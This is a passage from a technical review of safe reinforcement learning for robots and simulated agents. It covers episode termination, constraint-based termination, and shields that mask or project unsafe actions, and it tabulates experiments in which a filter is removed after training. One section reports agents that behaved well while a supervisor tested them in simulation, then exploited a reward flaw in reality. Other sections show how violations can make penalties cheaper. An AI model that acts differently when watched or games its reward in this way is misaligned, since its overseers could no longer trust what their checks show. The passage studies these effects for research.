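Under hard termination, any violation always ends the episode, so the agent never experiences what follows. If one pool of lava would scorch a robot's foot and another would destroy the robot, both have a future value of 0, and the reward critic can predict reward without telling them apart. The agent also doesn't learn how to climb out.

Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an ideal policy would never need to know what to do after a violation. In their analysis, termination replaces all the forbidden states with a single end state, which makes learning more efficient because the agent doesn't have to learn anything about the inside of the hazard. For a map of 100 cells, 40 of them lava, their bound implies that the worst-case loss of reward during learning is at least 100/61, or about 1.6, times as large without termination.

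Ending the episode when an agent meets a hazard can help a great deal in practice. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, simulated hopping and walking robots learned to move when a fall ended the episode and failed to learn when it did not. But termination also shrinks the region the agent explores. In a maze bounded by lava, a randomly moving agent visited a much smaller area with termination than without it. To help their agent generalize beyond that area, the researchers gave it a recurrent network that summarized its recent steps. This agent succeeded in 10 out of 10 attempts at an easy maze and 8 out of 10 at a hard one, while a Lagrangian agent succeeded in 3 out of 10 and 1 out of 10. The two agents differed in their networks as well as their safeguards, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to termination alone.

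A robot that has to get up after a fall needs training data from after the fall, which is lost if the episode ends there. *Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to follow recorded movements. When the robot fell or strayed too far from the recording, the episode continued, with a 0.005 probability of ending at each step until the robot recovered. At 50 steps per second, a robot that stays down gets 4 seconds on average, but it has only a 37% chance of getting the full 4 seconds. The policy learned to recover without any reward designed for getting up.

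Extra time on the ground gives an agent experience of falling but does not by itself teach it which falls are worse. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) keeps termination to a minimum for the same reason as *Stubborn*, and grades falls by adding penalties for body collisions and sudden changes in momentum.

### When there is no reward to lose

Before an agent has found any reward, it has no reason to avoid termination. A critic that predicts 0 everywhere assigns the same value to hitting a wall as to flying on, even though each collision cuts short the agent's search for the goal.

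*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated spaceship task. The ship earned 1,000 points at its target and 0 elsewhere, and touching a wall ended the episode. A standard algorithm never converged to a reasonable policy. The researchers attributed this failure to the frequent terminations, which impeded learning because rewards were so sparse. When they added a component that corrected unsafe actions before the ship reached a wall, the same algorithm learned quickly.

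They also tried a penalty of 1,000 near the walls without the correcting component, which made matters worse. They did not explain why. One possibility is that a ship in the penalty zone could stop incurring the penalty by hitting the wall.

### Constraints as Terminations

In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) replaced the all-or-nothing ending of the episode with a graded one. They objected that hard termination can make the agent too conservative to explore, and that it gives no guidance on recovery because every state inside the forbidden region leads to the same immediate end.

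Their method computes a termination probability δ at each step:

1. For each constraint, measure how far the robot exceeds the limit. The excess is 0 if it stays within it.
2. Divide the excess by a running estimate of the largest recent excess for that constraint, and cap the result at 1.
3. Multiply by p_max, the highest termination probability the designer allows for that constraint.
4. Take the largest result across all constraints as δ.
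5. Multiply the current reward by (1 − δ), and put δ in place of d in the critic's target, which multiplies the future reward by (1 − δ) too.

Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres and the robot applies 4.5. If the largest recent excess is 6 and p_max is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 1.5/6 = 0.0625, and the robot loses about 6% of its present and future reward. If the excess lasts ten steps, the robot loses nearly half of the reward that would have followed. The simulation keeps running, so the robot can learn which actions bring the torque back down. Those actions earn more reward because they stop the losses.

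The critic now has to predict more than it would under hard termination. Its target is lower the further the robot is over a limit and the longer it will take to recover. But a graded termination is a weaker deterrent. If stepping in lava had a δ of 0.25, the short route at the first fork would be worth 9.5 rather than 8.

Chane-Sane and colleagues divided their constraints into hard ones, such as knee collisions, with p_max = 1, and soft ones, including torque, whose p_max rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They first compared methods on a simulated four-legged robot walking on flat ground. When any violation ended the reward completely, the robot received no reward. They suggest this was because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so never gets useful feedback. Constraints as Terminations received an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the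 time. Another constrained method, based on penalties, received 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time.

The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real robot, Solo-12, over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. With the first policy, the robot got over the obstacles in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. With another, trained with following the commanded speed as a constraint, it succeeded in 90.6% of attempts and exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time. Most of the difference came from climbing stairs sideways, which the robot often did not attempt under the first policy. Graded termination can therefore train a capable robot, but these figures do not measure whether its network distinguishes one kind of danger from another.

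There is reason to expect gaps in what the critic represents. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the largest result counts towards δ. A robot that breaks several limits at once therefore loses no more at that step than one that breaks only the worst of them, so its critic gains little from encoding the others.

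Survival is also a poor measure of total harm. Milosevic and colleagues studied a version in which each unit of harm reduces the chance of continuing by the same factor. They proved that the overall survival probability can stay fixed while expected harm grows without limit. Suppose a policy causes no harm in four episodes out of five and 50 units in the fifth, and the chance of continuing after harm c is e^(−0.1c). The overall survival probability is then 0.801. Raising the 50 units to 500 lowers it only to 0.800, but raises expected harm from 10 to 100. In a simulated driving task where the original limit applied to total harm, one of their agents trained at fixed settings either broke the limit or lost most of its reward.

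### How a violation can make other penalties cheaper

Robot designers often combine constraints with ordinary penalties, for instance for using too much power. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues showed that the two interfere. If the task reward is r⁺ and the penalty is κψ, where ψ is the power used and κ its price, the agent receives

(1 − δ)(r⁺ − κψ) = (1 − δ)r⁺ − κ(1 − δ)ψ.

The factor (1 − δ) shrinks the penalty along with the reward. A robot that lunges at its target may both exceed a torque limit and use a lot of power. The researchers say such a policy is "rewarded twice over" because it gets whatever benefit motivated the violation and also receives a smaller penalty for using power. After a hard violation, where δ = 1, the power penalty is zero.

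If a step has a task reward of 1.2 and a power penalty of 2, the agent receives −0.8 without a violation, −0.6 with a violation at δ = 0.25, and 0 with one at δ = 1. But the agent also loses part of its future reward when it commits a violation, so a higher δ benefits it only if the penalty exceeds the task reward and the discounted future value combined. Otherwise the violation still lowers the agent's return, but by less than it would without the penalty.

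The proposed remedy is to make every reward non-negative. Instead of subtracting a penalty for power use, the designer adds a bonus of exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. The bonus is 1 when the robot uses no power, 0.37 when ψ = μ and 0.05 when ψ = 3μ. A violation can then only reduce the agent's total reward. One drawback is that the bonus is almost flat at high power, so predicting it hardly requires the critic to distinguish excessive use from extreme use, whereas predicting a linear penalty would. Positive rewards can also encourage an agent to prolong an episode, as in the imitation experiments, but these robots trained in 10-second episodes and could not gain by stalling.

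Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested the complete design on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, under lunar gravity. In 5,000 episodes, the robot never broke a hard constraint. It exceeded the knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a robot trained without soft constraints. It exceeded its speed limit 11.58% of the time, partly because it could reach the most distant targets only by moving at the limit for the whole episode. These comparisons varied the constraints but kept the positive rewards, so only the algebra supports the case against penalties.

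The scaling in step 2 causes a further problem when a task has several phases. Each constraint has one scale, set by its largest violation anywhere in the task. If one phase produces an excess of 100 and a more delicate phase an excess of 2, then with p_max = 0.25 the delicate phase has a δ of only 0.005. Even a serious excess in that phase barely changes the critic's target, so training puts little pressure on the network to encode it. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem when training a simulated spacecraft to approach, grip and steady a tumbling object. They split each affected constraint into a loose limit that always applied and a tight one that applied only around contact, each with its own scale. The full system succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials, while versions with a single constraint failed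 as predicted.

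## Theory: what an agent learns when a shield blocks its dangerous actions

Under a reward penalty, a harm budget or termination, an agent has to step in the lava at least a few times before training can discourage it. A working shield prevents even those first steps. A cost critic trained on the shielded agent's experience would have only zero costs to predict, unless the designer added recorded examples of harm. The agent can learn about the lava only from the way the shield changes its actions.

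### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways for a shield to intervene. Masking, a form of pre-shielding, sets the probability of every unsafe action to 0 and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Replacement and projection are forms of post-shielding. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or a fixed failsafe such as braking, while projection swaps it for the nearest safe action. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, so engineers mostly use it for continuous quantities such as steering angles and motor forces.

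All three rely on a test that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. To guarantee safety, the test must look ahead and never pass an unsafe action, and in practice it may reject some safe ones too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Once the tank's valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 2 litres flow in per second, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. An agent that trains under this shield never experiences an overflow. If it learns to keep the valve closed above some limit, that limit is 93 litres, which depends on the shield's calculation as well as on the size of the tank.

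### Which action gets the credit

Krasowski and colleagues list four options for what the learning algorithm can record when a shield replaces an agent's proposed action: the proposal, the proposal with a penalty for triggering the shield, the executed action, or both the executed action and the penalized proposal. In a masked agent with a fixed set of actions, the proposal and the executed action are always the same.

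At the fork, the shield blocks the short route and sends the agent along the long one, which returns 7. If the algorithm records only executed actions, it never updates the value of the short route, so in a table of values that entry keeps the designer's initial value. If that value is 0, the agent soon prefers the long route. If it is 20, the agent proposes the short route in every episode and will take it as soon as the shield is removed.

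Masking leads to the same result. After masking, the probability of the long route does not depend on the network's score for the short route, so training at this fork does not push that score up or down. In a neural network, training elsewhere can still change the score. An agent that has often earned 10 on short routes without lava may well assign 10 to this one too.

If the algorithm credits the outcome to the proposal, the agent gets 7 whichever route it proposes, so it has no reason to prefer either. Without the shield, an agent that chose between them by tossing a coin would step in lava in a tenth of its episodes. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that with this kind of credit, an agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

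A charge of 1 for each blocked proposal lowers the short route to 6 and restores a preference for the long one.

| What the algorithm records | Short route | Long route | Preference without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | starting value | 7 | depends on the starting value |
| Proposed action | 7 | 7 | none |
| Proposed action, with a charge of 1 | 6 | 7 | long |

Any charge above 0 would be enough here, whereas an ordinary penalty for stepping in lava has to exceed 15. The shield has already removed the short route's advantage, and the agent incurs the charge every time it proposes that route, not just in one episode out of five. The resulting preference may be fragile, because if the agent keeps learning after the shield is gone, its first trip along the short route that avoids the lava returns 10 and starts to weaken the preference.

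A shield can also penalize the agent without the designer adding a penalty. If the shield's failsafe makes the agent stop and walk back, and this reduces the return by 1, the short route's return is again 6. What an agent learns from a shield therefore depends partly on what the shield substitutes for the blocked action.

With only two routes, projection gives the same results as replacement, because the long route is the only safe alternative and therefore the nearest.

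Designers record blocked actions in different ways. Of the 17 general replacement and projection methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey, six record the agent's proposed action with a penalty, five record it without one, and two record the executed action. The remaining four use a special algorithm, apply the shield only after training, or do not fit the classification. A finding about one shielded agent may therefore not apply to another.

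Krasowski and colleagues also compared the options in a simulated task where a drone has to hold its position. They trained five algorithms ten times each. With both replacement and projection, penalizing blocked proposals produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The reward was also higher than in training without a shield. The lower intervention rate suggests that the policy had learned something about the limits of the safe region. But staying close to the target position also keeps the drone safe, so the policy could have learned to avoid interventions from the task reward alone.

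The penalty can also make the agent worse at its task. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path. Agents that were penalized or proposed one action at a time settled on worse paths.

### When lava looks like a wall

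If the agent trains at many forks instead of one, some with lava and some without, the shield makes its return depend on whether lava is present. The agent gets 10 by taking the short route at a fork without lava, but the shield limits it to 7 at a fork with lava. To predict these returns accurately, the reward critic must distinguish the two kinds of fork. Without a safeguard, it would output 10 at both.

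Unlike the critic, the policy has no reason to encode the lava if blocked proposals carry no penalty. It can propose the short route everywhere and earn 10 where there is no lava and 7 where there is, which is the best possible result at both kinds of fork. A penalty for blocked proposals gives the policy a reason to encode the lava, because it must then propose the short route where there is no lava and the long route where there is. Without the penalty, an agent whose policy and critic share a network body might still encode the lava because of the critic, while an agent with separate bodies might encode it only in the critic.

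Even the critic may not represent lava as dangerous. Suppose a brick wall closes the short route at a third kind of fork. The agent has to take the long route and gets 7, exactly as it does when the shield blocks the way to the lava. The critic can output the same value at both forks, and the policy can propose the same route. A probe that separates forks with lava from open forks might therefore detect only that the short route is closed. A researcher could check for this by including walls in the test. If the agent is penalized for proposals that the shield blocks but not for walking into walls, its critic has to distinguish lava from walls.

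### Decision processes with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, developed a general theory of learning under intervention. To an ordinary decision process, with its states, actions and rewards, they add a function

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without intervention, this is simply the policy's own probability, π(a|s). With a shield at the fork, the probability of taking the long route is 1 for every policy. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the framework also covers a supervisor who tests an agent in one situation and then overrides it in another.

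In ordinary decision processes, several learning objectives lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that they can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the immediate reward, a is the executed action and s′ is the next state. P_A does not appear anywhere in this equation. The maximum covers every action in the next state, including those the shield would block. The solution is therefore the policy that would be best if nobody intervened.

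Reward maximization instead looks for the policy with the highest return while the intervention is in place, so the best policy depends on P_A. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep those that earn more, work this way. A third algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of one next action instead of the maximum. If it draws that action from the agent's own policy, it ignores interventions, as Q-learning does. If it uses the action the agent executed, it takes future interventions into account but not the current one.

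Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chose to work in a simulation or in reality, and in both it could exploit the flaw for extra reward. If it chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation and aborted the task if the policy exploited the flaw. Each algorithm led to the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs. Agents trained with Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor always stopped them. Agents trained with evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

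Taking interventions into account is sometimes desirable. In another test, a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward but made its later actions partly random. Q-learning agents drank it, while agents trained with evolution strategies avoided it.

These results mean that Q-learning can learn about the task as if the shield were not there, but it does not thereby learn that lava is dangerous. At the fork, the values without intervention are 10 for the short route and 7 for the long one, so the agent would prefer the short route unless the reward also included a large enough penalty for harm. Reward maximization gives no preference between the routes, because every policy returns 7 while the shield is on.

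Small changes to the algorithm can alter the result. In the masked version of Q-learning that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the update takes the maximum over safe actions only. The value of arriving at a fork with lava is then 7, regardless of the value stored in the table for the short route.

### What the convergence result requires

Langlois and Everitt's convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. They note that ordinary random exploration does not guarantee this when something modifies the agent's actions. A perfect shield breaks this condition because the agent never executes the dangerous actions it blocks. Even if the reward included a penalty of 20 for lava, the agent would never take the short route, so it could not learn that the route is worth 6.

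The result applies better to an imperfect supervisor. If a human overseer missed one attempt in a hundred, the agent would eventually learn the true value of the short route, but only by taking the risk that the overseer was there to prevent. Learning could also take a long time, because the agent has about a 33% chance of making five trips in a row without touching lava, and it would then still value the short route at 10.

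The proof also assumes a table that stores each value separately. A neural network can apply what it learned in one place to another, which could make its predictions more or less accurate. If the agent has met lava somewhere without a shield, its network may predict harm at the fork before the agent has ever taken the short route. If the agent has met only safe shortcuts, the network may predict a high return. The theory does not determine which happens, so answering this takes experiments, such as those with informed shields in the game Snake.

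If training records the action the agent proposed instead of the one executed, the shield becomes part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning then takes the shield's intervention into account, provided it depends only on the agent's choice in the current state. In the whisky example, the agent would learn to avoid the bottle. At the fork, it would learn that both routes are worth 7.

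### Action aliasing

Projection creates a further problem when actions are continuous. In a version of the example with open ground instead of two routes, the agent picks any line x between 0 and 10, and following that line gives a return of x. Lines above 7 pass too close to the lava, so the shield moves every such proposal back to 7. Proposals of 8, 9 and 10 therefore all lead to the same action and return. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing and compare its effects in two designs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

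In the first design, the projection is part of the environment. The critic evaluates proposals, so its target rises as the proposal goes from 0 to 7 and then stays flat. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the critic's prediction. At a proposal of 9 that slope is zero, so these algorithms leave the proposal unchanged.

This does no damage while the shield is on, because 7 is the best safe line. But if the return were highest at 5 and fell on either side, an agent that proposed 9 would keep executing 7 and get no signal that 5 was better.

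In the second design, the projection is the last layer of the policy, and the critic evaluates only executed actions. Training then has to pass the critic's slope back through the projection. If Φ(x) is the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes x, the chain rule gives

slope for the proposal = Φ′(x) × slope of the critic at Φ(x).

When x is above 7, Φ(x) is constant, so Φ′(x) = 0. The critic may correctly predict that 5 is better than 7, but its signal is multiplied by zero before it reaches the policy. When an action has several components, the signal disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe region, so the policy can still learn to move along the edge.

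Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same in both designs, but argued that aliasing does more damage in the second. In the first design, the learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors may leave enough slope for the policy to escape, whereas in the second the gradient is exactly zero.

The designs also differ in what the critic has to represent. In the first, it has to represent where the return stops rising, which gives it some information about the edge of the safe region. But it doesn't have to represent how far a proposal goes beyond that edge, so it can represent grazing the lava and walking into the middle of it the same way. In the second, the critic never evaluates a blocked proposal. The designer built the edge into the projection layer, so a probe that read this layer's output could detect the hazard even if the agent had learned nothing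 about it.

A common remedy in the first design is to subtract a penalty of w times the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action. With w = 1, proposals of 8, 9 and 10 are worth 6, 3 and −2 instead of 7 each. The critic then has to represent how far each proposal goes beyond the edge, and the penalty favors proposals closer to the edge.

In the second design, developers can add the squared distance directly to the policy's loss. This pushes proposed actions back to the edge of the safe region but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the discounted total of future penalties, which can push proposed actions into the interior of the safe region. This critic resembles a cost critic that counts interventions instead of harm. But as the agent stops proposing unsafe actions, the critic's targets shrink towards zero, much as a cost critic's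 do when violations become rare.

Markgraf and colleagues tested the designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, steadying a drone, steering around obstacles to a goal, and heating a building cheaply. They ran every combination seven times. They had proved that both designs give identical updates for one algorithm, A2C, and the results agreed with the proof. The other algorithm, TD3, has a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. Without remedies, TD3 did clearly better in three of the four tasks when the projection was part of the environment. When the projection was inside the policy, several runs failed to converge.

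The remedies fixed these failures. In every task, at least one improved version with the projection inside the policy matched or beat the penalized version of the other design, but such versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The penalties clearly improved A2C's return in the pendulum and drone tasks but slightly lowered it in the obstacle task, where the best safe path runs close to the unsafe region. All of these agents had a working shield, so their returns do not show how an agent would behave without one.

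### When the shield stays in place

If the shield is never removed, the policy may not need to represent the hazard. An agent that always proposes the short route at the fork is safe as long as the shield redirects it, and it gets the best return any safe agent could get.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. It defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. The theorem assumes that the agent starts inside this region, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and filter do not change over time. If a policy is optimal in the filtered environment and runs through the same filter after training, it does as well as the best policy that never causes harm.

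The filter does not change the actions of a policy that chooses only safe ones, so the best return in the filtered environment is at least as high as the best safe return. The filter also turns any policy's proposals into safe actions, so no policy can do better than the best safe one. The two returns are therefore equal.

At the fork, this best return is 7. Always proposing the long route achieves it, and so does always proposing the short route, so both policies are optimal under the theorem. Without the filter, however, the short-route policy would step in lava in a fifth of its episodes. The theorem also depends on the filter being permissive enough. On the open ground, a filter that blocked every line above 5 would limit the agent to a return of 5, while a perfect filter would allow 7.

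Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car, which had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive around a circle inside walls in the other. Before allowing an action, their stricter filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre to check that the car could still stop safely. This filter prevented every violation during training in all five runs of each task. The agent trained with it had final returns that matched or exceeded those of two comparison agents, one whose episodes ended at each violation and one trained under a harm budget. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison agent committed.

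### Policies that adapt to their filter

Even with a permanent filter, a policy can benefit from learning when the filter will intervene. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of the field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a safety filter, then trained the playing policies with the filter active and without any reward or penalty for safety. They report that the policies learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The likely reason is that an override interrupts the robot's play, so it acts like the failsafe at the fork that reduces return by 1 unit.

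The researchers compared this method with four others: termination, a reward penalty, a Lagrangian method and another method with a harm budget. The policies trained inside the filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided violations in 90.0%. When they added the same filter to the other policies after training, the share of games without a violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points. Those policies' win rates changed by at most 7.4 points, and the best of them won only 53.5% of its games. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct.

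All these agents had the same network architecture and training schedule, and together they cover all four kinds of safeguard, so they would be well suited to a comparison of activations. However, the researchers measured only behaviour. They also did not run the filter-trained policies without their filter, so it is unclear whether those policies had learned to avoid the hazards or only the overrides that made them lose games.

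*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explicitly divides the work among three networks. A safety critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action. A filter learns from the critic how to correct unsafe proposed actions. The task policy trains only on the task reward, with the filter in place. The critic and filter learn from a large store of past experience that includes unsafe moments, so they keep their examples of harm as the task policy changes. Harm therefore still has to occur during training, in this case in simulation.

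In a task where a car drove around a circle, the complete system had an average return of 19.20 and no violations. When the researchers trained the task policy without the filter and added the filter afterwards, the return fell to 8.96 and 98.44% of episodes were safe. When they trained a new task policy with an already trained filter that they kept fixed, the return was 18.46 and there were no violations. The filter could therefore supply the safety knowledge for a policy it had not been trained with, but the policy still had to learn its task with the filter in place.

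Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering protected areas. The robot stayed out of them in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80.37% for a walking policy trained without a filter or any safety terms. In a system like this, a probe for hazards should work best on the safety critic and the filter, because their training depends directly on harm. A low score on the task policy would be a reason not to use that policy without its filter, though the complete system could still have the information.

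## Experiments that remove the safeguard after training

In theory, whether a shielded agent would step in lava once its shield is gone depends on details such as its network's starting values and what its algorithm records. Experiments can show what happens in particular cases. Researchers usually train one agent with a shield and another without, then test both with the shield off. Testing both with the shield on as well shows how much of each agent's safety comes from the shield rather than its own policy.

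The agent without a shield usually has other safeguards. In most of these experiments, it receives a fixed penalty for each violation, and the violation often ends the episode. The experiments therefore mostly compare learning under a shield with learning from penalties and termination.

### Snake with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield calculated the probability that each corridor would lead to a collision within the next 15 steps, and it blocked corridors where that probability was above a threshold. The threshold was 1% for a strict shield and 50% for a permissive one.

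The researchers gave their main agent rewards that encouraged recklessness: 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a defeat and −50 for a tie. They trained it for 270,000 steps under four conditions: with no shield, with a strict shield that only blocked actions, and with strict and permissive versions of what they call an informed shield. At every crossing the agent reached, an informed shield also gave it −100 for each blocked corridor, whether or not the agent had tried to enter it.

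Each trained policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield off | Average reward, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

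Adding the shield at test time gave 43 more wins to the agent trained without one and 208 more to the agent trained with the strict shield. In theory, a network could generalize to blocked actions either safely or unsafely, and here it generalized unsafely. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a blocked action can seem like a safe alternative to the agent because it has never received a negative reward for taking it.

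With the shield on, the four agents performed almost equally well. They never lost through a collision and lost only when the other snake finished its apples first. This fits Oh and colleagues' theorem about filters that stay in place. Wu and colleagues also call it critical to use the same filter during and after training.

Rewards during training poorly predicted performance without the shield. All three shielded agents earned more than the unshielded agent during training but did worse than it when tested without the shield.

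### Why penalizing blocked actions helped only partly

When tested without a shield, the strict informed agent recovered 78 of the 172 wins separating the unshielded agent from the shielded one, and the permissive informed agent recovered 43.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed shield's penalties came too early. The shield penalizes actions that could lead to a collision later rather than the action that immediately causes it, which may make it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is.

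If this were the main problem, the agent should have learned more from the permissive shield, which penalized only corridors where a collision was more likely than not. The strict shield also penalized many that would almost always have been harmless, but the agent trained with the strict informed shield won 35 more games. This is weak evidence by itself, since luck in the test games alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen, and the researchers report only one policy per condition. Results from a second, more cautious agent, which received no reward for cutting off its opponent, give some support. Again, the strict informed shield clearly reduced collisions in unshielded play, while the permissive one did not.

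An alternative explanation is that training did not cover the positions the agent meets once the shield is off. The strict shield gives the agent information about many more corridors, but only at crossings it reaches while shielded. Without the shield, a single risky turn can take the snake into positions it has never seen. The size of the penalty may also matter. An informed shield applies the same penalty of 100 to a 2% risk and to a certain collision, so the agent cannot learn from the penalties which of two blocked corridors is worse. An unshielded agent learns from outcomes, and a 2% risk of losing a game it would otherwise win reduces its outcome by only 4 points on average.

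A larger set of experiments also suggests that early penalties can work. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and safeguard. Run time assurance is their term for a filter that overrides unsafe actions. It stepped in before a violation, so its penalties also came early. The agents had to balance a pendulum in one task and, in the others, dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions at less than 0.2 metres per second.

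The table shows the share of successful attempts for agents trained with one algorithm, PPO, and one type of filter.

| Task | Penalty for overrides | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

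In the three-dimensional docking task, agents that were penalised for overrides docked just as well without the filter. In the two-dimensional version, the penalty reduced dependence on the filter but did not remove it. The pendulum agents never needed the filter, probably because their ordinary reward already fell as the pendulum leaned over. A policy can therefore pass a removal test because its ordinary reward already encourages the safe behaviour.

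Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. Under the same conditions, some seeds produced a dependent agent and others did not, which is a reason for caution about the Snake results. Agents that trained without a filter but were penalized for violations were consistently among the best when tested without one. Among the filters, those that switched to a backup controller only at the last moment gave the best results. Filters that made small corrections earlier produced weaker policies, which the researchers attribute to the agents having less freedom to explore.

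### A car that meets obstacles in new places

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in a driving simulator, where a car had to follow a curved road past stationary pedestrians. The filter could correct only the steering. The researchers trained one agent on an empty road, one with pedestrians and no filter, and one with pedestrians and the filter, each for 6,000 episodes. They then tested each agent for 200 episodes, first with pedestrians placed as in training and then with each pedestrian shifted at random, typically by a metre or two.

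| Training | Episodes with a collision, usual places | Episodes with a collision, shifted places |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road, no filter | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% | 34% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 44% | 60% |

These figures are for the filter off. With it on, no agent hit a pedestrian in more than 0.5% of episodes in either test.

The filtered agent hit far fewer pedestrians than the agent trained on the empty road, so it had learned something about avoiding them. It had only three collisions during training, but its reward also included a term for keeping its distance from obstacles, so it could learn from near misses. A cost critic can learn in much the same way from a cost that rises before contact.

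Even the agent from the empty road hit fewer pedestrians after the shift, so the shift must have moved some of them out of its way. Compared with that agent, the unfiltered agent avoided 91% of collisions when pedestrians stood in the usual places and 57% when they stood in the shifted ones. The filtered agent avoided 56% and 25%, respectively. Both agents had partly learned where pedestrians usually stood, even though their networks received the distance and angle to the obstacle as input.

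The collision rate may make the filtered agent look safer than it is. Hitting the curb also ends an episode, so a car that hits the curb first cannot go on to hit a pedestrian. By the end of training, the filtered agent was hitting the curb in 30% of episodes and the unfiltered one in 8%, because the filter steered the car away from pedestrians and towards the curb.

### How strongly to penalize corrections

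*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may come to rely on a filter used during training. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how the size of the penalty for the filter's corrections affects this reliance in a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The penalty for each correction was α times its squared size. Perfect tracking would have earned a return of 250, but the path went slightly outside the area where the drone was allowed to fly.

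| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the drone could barely follow the path without its filter. A likely reason is action aliasing, which a weak penalty does little to correct. An engineer who tuned α for the best return with the filter on would choose α = 1, and that policy loses 85% of its return without the filter.

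The return measures how well the drone follows the path and does not account for safety. All the policies broke the limits once the filter was off, though larger penalties led to fewer violations. At α = 10, the drone had learned to fly without the filter but did not reliably stay within its limits. The results varied widely across the five training runs and the starting positions, with a standard deviation of 50 at α = 10.

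### An override compared with a Lagrangian penalty

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared an override with Lagrangian training on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and keeping a quadrotor hovering. At each decision, the agent chose a control action and how long to hold it. It received more reward for holding actions longer, but doing so left it less able to correct a tilt in time.

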